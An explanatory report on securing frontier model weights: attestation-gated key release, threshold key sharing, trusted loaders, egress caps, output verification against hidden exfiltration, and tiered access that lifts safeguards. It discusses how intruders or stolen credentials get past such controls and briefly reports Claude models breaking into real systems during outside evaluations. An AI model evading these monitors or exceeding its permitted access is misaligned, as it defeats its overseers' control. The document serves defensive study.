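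Frequent updates make careful approval harder, because every update to the inference server produces a new hash that somebody has to review if the measurement covers the whole serving stack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a general-purpose program that can load many different models and so rarely needs to change. Anthropic's plan to let only a small loader handle decrypted weights would further reduce the amount of software to review.

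### Where should the key service run?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, under the model owner's account. Some of these services can already check attestation reports, but the decryption policy is then only as safe as the account. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud can find the encrypted weights in storage, look up which key protects them, and edit the policy to let himself decrypt them without an approved machine or a forged report.

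The owner can avoid this by running a key service on separate machines, perhaps at another company. The cloud account then has no control over the policy. But the owner has to secure a network connection to the key service, protect its keys and write the code that checks attestation reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that mistakes are easy to make in this work. A small operator may well be safer with a cloud company's service.

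The key service can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key is created there and never leaves. This removes the outside connection, but some protected environments have no lasting storage of their own, so the key exists only in memory. If every copy of the service stops at once, the key is lost and the weights can no longer be decrypted.

For a particularly dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. This gives an intruder much less time to send requests. The approach suits a model that a few researchers load once a week, but a public service that adds servers whenever traffic rises would have to keep its key service connected almost all the time.

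The key service should log every key release. NVIDIA's requirements exclude prompts, responses, weights and keys from that log, so that people can review it without gaining access to any of these.

### Running a model on someone else's machines

Key release matters most when the model's owner doesn't control the hardware. A bank or a government may insist on running a model in its own data centre, where its administrators could normally copy the weights from memory. Several companies have published designs for this situation or a closely related one:

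| Design | Who controls key release | What the check covers | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The model's owner, in any of the three places above | The protected program, on the processor or the accelerator | Reference design |
| NVIDIA | A designated key-release authority | Processor, GPU, firmware, disk image and launch settings | Reference architecture |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | The customer decides whether to send prompts; Cohere describes no key release for weights | Processor, GPU and the software in the protected virtual machine | Customer product |
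| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | A key broker that applies the model builder's conditions | Processor, running software and, if required, GPU | Developer preview |
| Corvex's Secure Model Weights | The model's builder | Host hardware and software | Early availability |

In NVIDIA's design, the model provider builds the disk image, encrypts the weights and places the keys and policy in an on-premises key service. The customer's staff run the machines. A separate key-release authority decides whether to release the keys, and by default it can't administer the host or the virtual machine. The company that supplies the confidential-computing software gets no model keys unless it has agreed to run the key service.

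This separation is essential because a customer who could edit the policy could approve an image that copies the weights. The attestation checks would then protect the model from everyone except the customer. Putting the key service in the customer's building is less of a problem if the customer can't change the service's policy or read its memory. The contract should therefore specify who may change the policy, as well as who owns the machine.

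Cohere uses attestation mainly to protect the customer. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the customer's software checks the protected environment before sending a prompt, and Cohere can't read the prompts or responses. Intel Trust Authority, an online service, compares the machine's evidence with the expected measurements. On Intel processors, the customer therefore depends on Intel for both the hardware and the check on it. Cohere offers an optional service for verifying the verifier, but Intel provides that too, so the customer still relies on Intel. The same kind of evidence could control the release of weights, but Cohere's documentation covers only prompts and responses.

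OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, designed its standard to protect the model from the customer. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes an exchange very similar to the protocol above. The protected software requests a single-use challenge, and its attestation binds together the challenge, the software measurement and a transport key. The key broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the data key for that machine only.

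OPAQUE reports that it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but its public demonstration runs the key broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 public tests also use invented evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They can show that the program follows its rules, but an owner would need to test it separately on the actual hardware. As Help Net Security points out, even a correct check can't detect a report signed with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip.

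The standard also lets a model's builder withdraw access if conditions change. Withdrawing access can reliably stop later key releases, but it works on a server that is already running only if the approved software deletes the key or shuts down.

Corvex makes the strongest claim, that the private key for the exchange exists only in protected GPU memory and that unencrypted weights never enter the server's main memory. In NVIDIA's published flow, the key goes to the virtual machine, which runs on the main processor. Corvex's design would leave less software to trust, but the claim comes from a press release and would need independent testing.

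### Approval by several people

A single administrator who can change the policy can release the weights, no matter what the policy requires machines to prove. One remedy is to require signatures from several people before the key service accepts a policy change or releases a key. This is simple, and the owner can easily replace an approver who leaves. But the key service still holds the whole key, so an intruder who controls the service can release the key without the signatures.

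Threshold key sharing closes this gap by dividing the key so that no single person or machine has all of it. In the standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number *S* hidden in a formula. For a scheme in which any three of five holders can recover the key, the formula is

*f*(*x*) = *S* + *ax* + *bx*² (mod *p*)

Here *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key, and *a* and *b* are random. "Mod *p*" means taking the remainder after division by *p*. Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on.

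A small example shows how this works. Let *p* = 17, *S* = 7, *a* = 4 and *b* = 3. The five shares are then 14, 10, 12, 3 and 0. Three points determine a quadratic formula, so any three holders can work out *S*. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the calculation is

*S* = 3 × 14 − 3 × 10 + 12 = 24 = 7 (mod 17)

Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. If a thief has the shares 14 and 10, every value of *S* from 0 to 16 is still possible, because each one fits exactly one value of the missing third share.

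An attacker must therefore corrupt three holders to get the key, and two holders can be unavailable without blocking a legitimate release. In general, if any *t* of *n* holders can recover the key, an attacker needs *t* of them and the owner can do without *n* − *t*. The table shows the tradeoff for five holders, assuming that each has a 5% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed:

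| Holders required | Chance that an attacker has enough shares | Chance that a legitimate release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Three of five gives reasonable protection on both sides. The percentages are illustrative and assume that the holders fail independently. Five employees who use the same login system could all lose their shares in one break-in. If three of the five work in one department, their manager may be able to pressure all three. The owner should spread the shares across teams, systems and perhaps outside organizations, so that none of them holds three.

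The holders also need a safe place to combine their shares. If they send the shares to an administrator's laptop, anyone who controls the laptop gets the key. It is safer for each holder to run a small verifier that checks the server's attestation and encrypts the holder's share to the server's one-time key. The shares are then combined only inside the approved machine. An attacker would have to compromise three verifiers or find a flaw common to all of them.

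If the holders have shares of the wrapping key *K*, however, the server would learn a key that might also protect other models. They can avoid this by holding shares of each model's data key instead, or by using threshold decryption, in which each holder applies its share of *K* to the wrapped key and returns a partial result. Three partial results reveal *D* without anyone reassembling *K*.

A corrupt holder could send a false share instead of refusing. The server would detect this because authenticated decryption fails with the wrong key, and it could then try another set of three shares. Five shares form ten such sets, and even if two shares are false, one set contains no false shares.

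Setting up the scheme is a weak point, because the machine that first creates and divides the key sees all of it. That machine should be an HSM or a protected environment, and it should delete the key afterwards. Holders can also refresh their shares from time to time by adding a new random formula *g* with *g*(0) = 0:

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)

Refreshing the shares leaves the key unchanged, but old shares can't be combined with new ones. If the holders refresh the shares every year and destroy the old ones, an attacker who steals one share a year would never collect three that work together.

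People can't sensibly approve every key release for a large service. If 1,000 servers each restart once a week, the key service handles about 143 releases a day. Requiring three people to approve each one would mean about 429 approvals a day, and people would soon give them without looking. It makes more sense for automated holders to check each server and for people to approve rare events, such as a new software measurement, a firmware exception or the first use of an unreleased model.

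The five-holder scheme illustrates how a weight-key service could work. SafetyPin's prototype shows that a related design can run on real devices.

### What RAND's security levels require

RAND, a US research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND (2024) based them largely on interviews with security and AI experts. Each level includes the requirements of those below it. The measures most relevant to key release begin at the second:

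| Level | Intended to stop | Storage and keys | Access | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional attackers | Weights only on servers; all keys in a key management system | Multifactor login with hardware keys | Not required |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices | Approval by several people; software interfaces that make copying difficult | Not required |
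| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Special hardware for every external interface | Required "when available" |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware | No alternative way to recover keys; supervision of everyone on site | Carried over from SL4 |

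RAND described confidential computing as feasible in the near term but not ready for production as of mid-2024. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report three further conditions for using it at SL4 and SL5. The protected environment must resist physical attacks and must generate and store the weight-encryption key itself, and its code must be specified in advance, audited and signed.

Most of the designs above do not meet these conditions, so buying confidential-computing hardware is not enough to reach SL4. NVIDIA and Cohere exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop, and OPAQUE acknowledges them as an unsolved problem. A key service that keeps *K* in an outside HSM also does not meet the requirement to keep the key inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND effectively requires the key service to run inside that environment too.

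The ban on key recovery at SL5 also limits threshold sharing. A three-of-five scheme has built-in redundancy, and an owner could argue that all five shares are part of the normal use of the key. A sixth copy, kept in a safe in case too many holders lose their shares, would clearly break the rule. An owner who follows the rule accepts that some failures could make the encrypted weights permanently unreadable.

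The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the weights could stay secure only if a few dozen people at most had access to them. Others considered that limit unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND suggests that better interfaces could ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run an experiment on the weights may not need permission to copy them.

### Later standards

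Newer documents specify these requirements in more detail but do not establish a single method of key release. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from a widely used NIST catalogue, against 31 likely forms of attack. RAND expects that an organization could introduce them within six to twelve months.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also recommends secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) for processing data. Its separate list of controls for model weights includes encryption, hardware-based encryption and role-based access, but not attestation. A company could follow that list and still give the decryption key to any server with the right account, even if an intruder had changed the server's software.

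*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes the largest change, which is to have the accelerator itself protect the weights. The accelerator would have its own identity, store its own keys, run only signed code and deny the host access. The weights would arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the accelerator, so compromising the main processor would no longer expose them. Two people would have to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models.

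Current chips can't fully do this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on a protected environment on the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so the draft urges AI companies to ask for them now. The task force behind the draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

The draft also assumes a network with no connection to the outside world, which the developer uses for training, research and internal work. A model that customers reach over the internet can't run there, so its key service has to answer servers in a connected data centre. In its 2024 report, RAND considered SL5 protection impossible in such a data centre with existing products, and therefore recommended developing devices like HSMs with an interface for machine learning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues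 for dedicated hardware to protect weights where a TEE isn't secure enough, such as in highly sensitive national security work.

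## What protects the weights after the key has been released?

A key service can't control what a server does with a key after releasing it. The server decrypts the weights, copies them into the accelerators' memory and keeps them there for as long as it runs, because the model needs them for every token. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips restricts which programs may read the GPU's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every use would slow the model too much.

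Once the key has been released, an attacker who takes over the inference server doesn't need it and only has to get the weights out of the data centre. Jain and colleagues built software that scatters the weights across the GPU's memory to make a raw copy hard to reassemble. It is designed to protect against attackers elsewhere on shared hardware. It doesn't stop an intruder in the serving software, because that software must be able to locate every piece.

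The owner can defend against that intruder by keeping readable weights away from most of the serving software, or by making any attempt to move them out slow and easy to notice.

### The trusted loader

In an ordinary inference server, the software that schedules requests runs together with the software that handles decrypted weights. In June 2025, Anthropic proposed separating them by having only a small loader handle the decrypted weights. Engineers can then change the rest of the server often without affecting the security of the weights.

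The loader runs in its own virtual machine and presents itself to the inference server as a "virtual accelerator", so the server sends it work much as it would send work to a real chip:

1. A keyserver checks the loader's attestation and releases the decryption keys to it.
2. The loader receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them and sends them to the accelerator.
3. The inference server submits a program for the accelerator to run. The loader accepts it only if it carries a valid signature.
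4. The API server encrypts the user's prompt and passes it to the inference server, which forwards it without being able to read it. The loader decrypts the prompt just before sending it to the accelerator.
5. The loader encrypts the model's answer before returning it.

The loader doesn't depend on the details of any model's architecture, so a new model need not require a new loader.

The signature in step 3 is essential because an accelerator runs any program it receives, including one that returns the weights. In Anthropic's design, a secured build server signs a program only after several engineers have reviewed its code. To run a malicious program, an attacker would have to get it past the reviewers or take over the build server, much as attackers exploited LiteLLM's build system. An attacker could also call approved programs in any order and with any input, so reviewers have to consider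 what each program could return to a hostile caller. For example, a debugging tool that returns part of the accelerator's memory would be enough to leak weights.

Anthropic says that if the loader runs correctly, the weights and prompts stay confidential whatever the rest of the system does. An intruder in the inference server might still be able to run the model through the loader, but couldn't steal it.

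The full design calls for memory that the hardware encrypts, no debugging features, and cryptographic proof that the right software is running. Anthropic planned to omit only the encrypted memory from its own version, because the technology for sharing it with an accelerator was still immature. Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. A dishonest administrator at a cloud provider could therefore copy the weights as the loader decrypts them.

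NVIDIA's design makes the opposite choice. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the whole model server runs inside the protected virtual machine, and approved callers reach it through one narrow network address. The two designs protect against different people:

| Attacker | Whole model server in a TEE (NVIDIA) | Separate loader (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
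| Intruder who exploits a bug in the model server | Can read the weights | Can only call approved programs |
| Administrator who controls the hypervisor | Should see only encrypted memory | Can read the weights |

A loader inside a TEE would protect against both, if the accelerator supported it. Anthropic urges chip designers to build confidential computing into their accelerators, which would reduce the hardware and software the owner has to trust.

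Anthropic called the proposal "just a sketch of our research" and said it was too soon to predict what features would follow. Its August 2026 list of security measures doesn't mention a loader, but that doesn't show whether one is in use. A forum post by an outsider, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, says Anthropic is probably building a private service of this kind and gives about 70% odds that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch one by mid-2027.

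### Limits on outgoing traffic

A language model's weights are far larger than its answers, so an operator can cap how much data leaves a server at a level that lets answers through but makes copying the weights take a long time. Anthropic mentions adding such a cap for servers that hold readable weights, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, report that the company already limits outgoing traffic.

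If the weights have size *W* and data can leave at rate *r*, the transfer takes

*t* = *W* / *r*

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits a second, an attacker could send them in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. With a cap of 1 megabit a second, sending them would take 8 million seconds, about 93 days. A less exact copy a quarter of the size would take about 23 days under the same cap.

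The cap would still leave room for ordinary work. A token is about 4 bytes of English text, so a server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends about 320,000 bits a second, a third of the cap. Images and audio would need more bandwidth.

A cap on outgoing data protects a large service less well. If 100 servers hold the same weights and each may send 1 megabit a second, an attacker who controls them all can send a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in 22 hours. The operator could set one cap for the whole group, but 100 busy servers need about 32 megabits a second for their answers alone. At that rate, an attacker could send out all the weights in 2.9 days. A cap therefore works best for servers that answer few people, such as those used for internal research.

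An attacker who used all of that capacity would crowd out the customers' answers, and the customers would notice. He could take a smaller share to avoid this, but the theft would take longer. Rinberg and colleagues explain that delay is valuable even if it doesn't stop him. A very fast theft is over before anyone can respond, but one that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to find it. If it takes months or years, the model may have lost most of its value by the time he has a full copy.

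The cap has to be outside the server, because an attacker who controls the server can remove any limit in its software. A switch or a separate network device can enforce it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, points to a simpler limit, which is the capacity of the network cable. A slow enough cable prevents a large transfer even if every security protocol fails.

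Every connection that could carry the weights out needs a limit, because an attacker will look for the fastest one. This includes connections from backups and from the machines engineers use to develop the model, which may also hold the weights. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend that inference servers send messages only in reply to incoming requests. An intruder then can't start a transfer from inside without an accomplice who sends requests from outside.

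### Checking the model's answers

With such an accomplice, an attacker could try to send the weights a little at a time inside answers that look normal. A cap on volume doesn't help much here because the service has to send answers anyway. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, studied how a separate verification server could detect this:

1. The API server records each prompt and answer, the exact version of the model, and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
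2. The verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each one and checks whether the model would have chosen the same tokens with that seed.
4. The security team investigates answers that differ too much.

Checking an answer takes much less server time than generating it. The verification server already has the complete answer, so it can calculate the probabilities for every token in one pass, while the original server had to produce the tokens one by one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that generation typically uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than checking.

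An honest server can give different answers to the same prompt, even with the same seed. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how busy the server is, which causes tiny rounding differences and occasionally a different token. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and combined the answers into a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation.

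The verification server therefore accepts any token that ordinary rounding could plausibly have produced. If it would accept *k* different tokens at some position, an attacker who wants to pass the check can send at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Without the check, he could choose from the model's whole vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token. The sum of these limits over all positions caps what he can send by any method, including methods not yet invented.

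Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four public models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information that could leave to less than 0.5%, which slows an attacker by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The same factor would extend the 2.9 days in the illustration above to about 19 months.

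The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the study's abstract puts it below 1% and its introduction gives 0.01%. At 1% of tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in 20 would contain any. An operator could handle either rate by looking for patterns over many answers, but would have to test the rate on its own service.

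The verification server can check a random sample of answers rather than all of them. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The study leaves each operator to decide how to combine evidence across users and machines, because nobody knows in advance how an attacker would spread the data.

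The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs the right code. | The attacker can make it approve anything. |
| The log contains every message exactly as it left. | Messages that are missing or altered escape the check. |
| The attacker can't predict which answers the server will check. | He can restrict himself to the others. |
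| Nobody can choose or influence the seeds. | The limit on what he can send no longer holds. |
| The inference server has no other way to send information. | The check never sees it. |

The assumption about the log is the hardest to meet if the attacker controls the whole serving stack. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the inference server but that the log of messages is reliable. If the attacker also controls the API server, that server can't be trusted to keep the log, and a separate device at the edge of the data centre would have to keep it. The study is also inconsistent about seeds, because its description of the attacker lets outside users choose them but its appendix requires that no attacker can.

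The verification server also needs its own readable copy of the weights, which gives attackers another target. But it has to send out very little. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking all its output except the verdict, which would make it far easier to isolate than a server that answers customers. It could run in a TEE or stay almost entirely disconnected, because it doesn't have to keep up with customers in real time.

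By default, this system detects theft but doesn't prevent it. The operator could hold each answer until it passes the check and regenerate any that fail, but every customer would wait longer. A lighter response is to slow down suspicious accounts or isolate the machines that produce suspicious answers. The check also reveals ordinary bugs, which gives an operator another reason to pay for it.

There is some doubt about how well this would work for a frontier model, because the tests used far smaller models and prompts from ordinary conversations. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might find prompts that leave more room for hidden data. Their tests also exclude speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Some versions of it would let more information through. The method also does not stop a competitor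 from training an imitation on the model's answers, even when those answers contain no hidden data.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists several changes that help protect the weights. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access (permission that lasts until someone removes it) to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

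Reducing the number of accounts with standing access leaves fewer credentials worth stealing. Blocking traffic by default limits where a server can send data, but an inference server still has to return answers, so that route stays open. A rate cap limits how much data the server can send. Identity checks make it harder for an intruder on one machine to pose as another service, but the intruder can still use the identity of the service they have taken over.

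The work began in early April, when Anthropic concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's defences were falling behind its growing use of AI agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. In July, after those targets were met, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during outside evaluations. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to those incidents, which happened in a third party's environment, but it counts its own models among possible threats to its systems.

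OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced isolated testing environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for model weights. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The post doesn't specify whether the encryption covers stored files, transfers between machines or memory in use, and encrypting stored files alone wouldn't protect the weights on a running server.

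Outsiders can't check any of these claims. Neither post gives the number of accounts that still have access, the exceptions to the traffic rules, the amount of data a server may send, or the conditions for releasing a key. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker would want these details too. An independent auditor could examine them in confidence, but neither company announced an audit of its weight security. Anthropic plans an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, but that review concerns the July and August incidents.

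### Testing weights without copying them

For some tests, outside evaluators need to do more than send prompts and read answers, but giving them a copy of the weights is risky. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this case as an example of accidental exposure. The study, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support.

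Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of possible tokens, or permission to retrain it on new data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. Deeper access makes an assessment more accurate, because an evaluator who sees only answers can easily misjudge what caused them.

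The experts rated the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals. They rated it as medium when evaluators can only send prompts, since someone could still train an imitation on the answers. Hurel and colleagues describe these ratings as indicative. They recommend trusted execution environments (TEEs) for access to weights, along with environments that block file exports and credentials that expire automatically. They also advise recording and reviewing each session. As of May 2026, they knew of no shared international standard for this kind of access.

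*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a "verifiable clean room" that would work this way. The paper comes from Tinfoil, which sells the confidential-computing platform the clean room would run on. The developer supplies the weights and the software to run them, and the evaluator supplies the test's data and code. Both agree on what will run. A TEE then runs the test and gives each of them an attestation of the software it used. Apart from the attestation, the evaluator receives only the results.

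Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested confidential computing on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Confidential computing slowed ordinary inference by 5% to 7%. The slowdown was 33% to 38% when the test also recorded the model's internal activity with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Most of the extra time comes from how the tool inspects each step of the computation. A GPU normally records the sequence of operations for one token and then repeats it on a single instruction from the main processor. With the tool, the processor has to issue hundreds of separate instructions, and confidential computing delays this communication. The percentages also exclude the time added by working step by step. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings for one set-up, working step by step raised the time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds even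 without confidential computing. With the tool and confidential computing together, it took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as ordinary inference. That is acceptable for an occasional audit but far too slow for serving customers.

The trial shows that such tests can run on a large model, but McCann-Sayles and Verma don't report that any developer of closed models has used the system.

A developer would still have to decide what may leave the clean room. An evaluator's program could return weights and label them as results, so someone has to review the code beforehand, as with the signed programs for Anthropic's loader. The evaluator could keep the test questions secret and show the developer only the code. The developer should also limit the total size of the results across all tests. If each test on a 1-terabyte model may return 1 gigabyte, a thousand tests could reveal all the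 weights.

The evaluator's concern is whether the tested model is the one customers use. An attestation can include a hash of the weights, but the hash identifies only the file in the clean room. To link that file to the public service, the developer would have to provide an attestation from its serving machines that contains the same hash.

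## How can a verifier control who may run the model?

Once a server has the weights in memory, it can answer any request that reaches it. In 2026 this became a safety problem as well as a billing problem, because developers began to sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. The public product and a version that helps write exploits now differ only in the software around the model.

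### One model, several sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and said that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 is open to everyone. Classifiers check its traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival). If they flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

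In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, although nobody tried to evade them. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Someone with a stolen Mythos 5 credential doesn't need a jailbreak, so stealing access becomes the easier route as the classifiers improve. Contractors had already used an improperly obtained API key to access the earlier Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to rud.is.

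A grant should list each safeguard it lifts instead of giving a single access level, because the safeguards don't follow a single order. Anthropic also planned a biology programme that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the successors also share one model, and names separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

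OpenAI divides access to its Astra model in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give a few testers access for advanced security work first and then extend it through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers for vetted customers. For now, OpenAI generally requires approval for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, before Astra refuses less:

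| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval for this model |

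Even after approval, the reduced safeguards are off by default. An administrator has to switch them on for particular users or projects, and the user then has to enable them for the request. This limits accidents, such as an employee's everyday chatbot running with reduced safeguards. It does little against a thief who has a key from an enabled project, because he can turn on the setting in his own requests.

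### What a customer has to prove

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, now has three tiers, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and testing whether a vulnerability is real | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID for individuals, with a live selfie if asked; business registration for organizations; multifactor login |
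| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of security work, phishing-resistant login, background checks, and control of devices and outgoing traffic |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users | All the Red Team security controls, single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices, and a detailed review with the US government |

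Here, an organization "attests" to its own security controls by declaring them, and no hardware signs the statement. Anthropic prefers outside evidence of a team's work, such as a public registry or a certificate it can check with the issuer. It also considers whom the work is for, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI requires stronger technical proof from individuals, who need an identity check, a paid plan and a certified physical security key. The key's private half must never leave the device, and when the customer registers the device, it sends OpenAI signed information about which model of security key it is. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Daybreak Red isn't open to individual applicants.

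A physical key makes it hard to steal a login, but an intruder who takes over a session after the user logs in doesn't need the key. Thieves also target account recovery, so OpenAI makes anyone who enters a recovery key wait 48 hours, and its support staff can't bypass the process.

API keys are a bigger weakness, because a copied key works without a login. Anthropic will stop accepting them for Defense Access on 15 December 2026, and until then they must expire within seven days. Programs will instead use Workload Identity Federation, in which the platform that runs a program confirms its identity with a short-lived token. Anthropic's instructions for Red Team Access conflict, because one passage requires new keys every seven days and another requires customers to turn keys off. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, so a thief with a copied key would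 also have to send requests through the customer's network.

Verification can also fail on the provider's side. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks on individuals, removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI also warns that an administrator's change to a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to reach the service. A five-minute grant would shorten that delay.

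Identity checks don't show whom a vetted customer is working for. The customer could enter a stranger's request under a valid grant. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restrict resale by contract. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service a customer offers to others, and in a managed service the buyer receives only results that the customer's staff have reviewed. OpenAI lets its Daybreak partners use the models on a client's behalf but not pass on access to the models.

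### Refusing a request at the loader

The two companies run access programmes, but their published instructions describe settings on accounts, workspaces and projects and do not describe an isolated component that enforces them. If ordinary serving software applies these settings, an intruder who controls that software can assign any access tier to their own requests.

The provider could have the trusted loader enforce the verifier's decisions. The verifier would sign a grant listing the model and the safeguards the grant lifts, and the customer's program would send the grant with a signed prompt. The loader would check both and send nothing to the accelerator if any check failed. An intruder in the scheduler couldn't bypass these checks, because only the loader would have the decrypted weights.

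As Anthropic describes it, the loader checks which programs run on the accelerator but not whose requests they serve, and adding that second check would be hard.

The customer signs the prompt as text, but the API server converts it to tokens before the loader receives it, so the loader would also need the text and would have to repeat the conversion. Because a server runs many customers' requests in one batch, the loader would need new code to tell which part of a batch belongs to which grant. It would also have to track each answer as the model generates it, or an intruder could pass the check with an approved prompt and then insert his own text as if the model had written it.

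All this code would become part of the trusted base. A provider could reduce the work by running the restricted tiers on separate servers, with one customer per batch, but this would use the hardware less efficiently.

### A signature from the safety classifier

A grant shows that a customer may use the model, but the verifier doesn't read the prompt. Anthropic has suggested that the loader might one day also require a signature from a safety classifier that checks the prompt, but it gave no design.

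In a simple version, the classifier reads the request *r* and, if it finds no problem, returns *c* = Sign(*classifier key*, *H*(*r*)). With *g* as the grant, the loader's rule is then

run *r* only if *g* is valid ∧ (*g* lifts the safeguard ∨ *c* is valid)

A Fable 5 customer would need both signatures for every request, while a vetted Mythos 5 customer would need only the grant, at least for cybersecurity.

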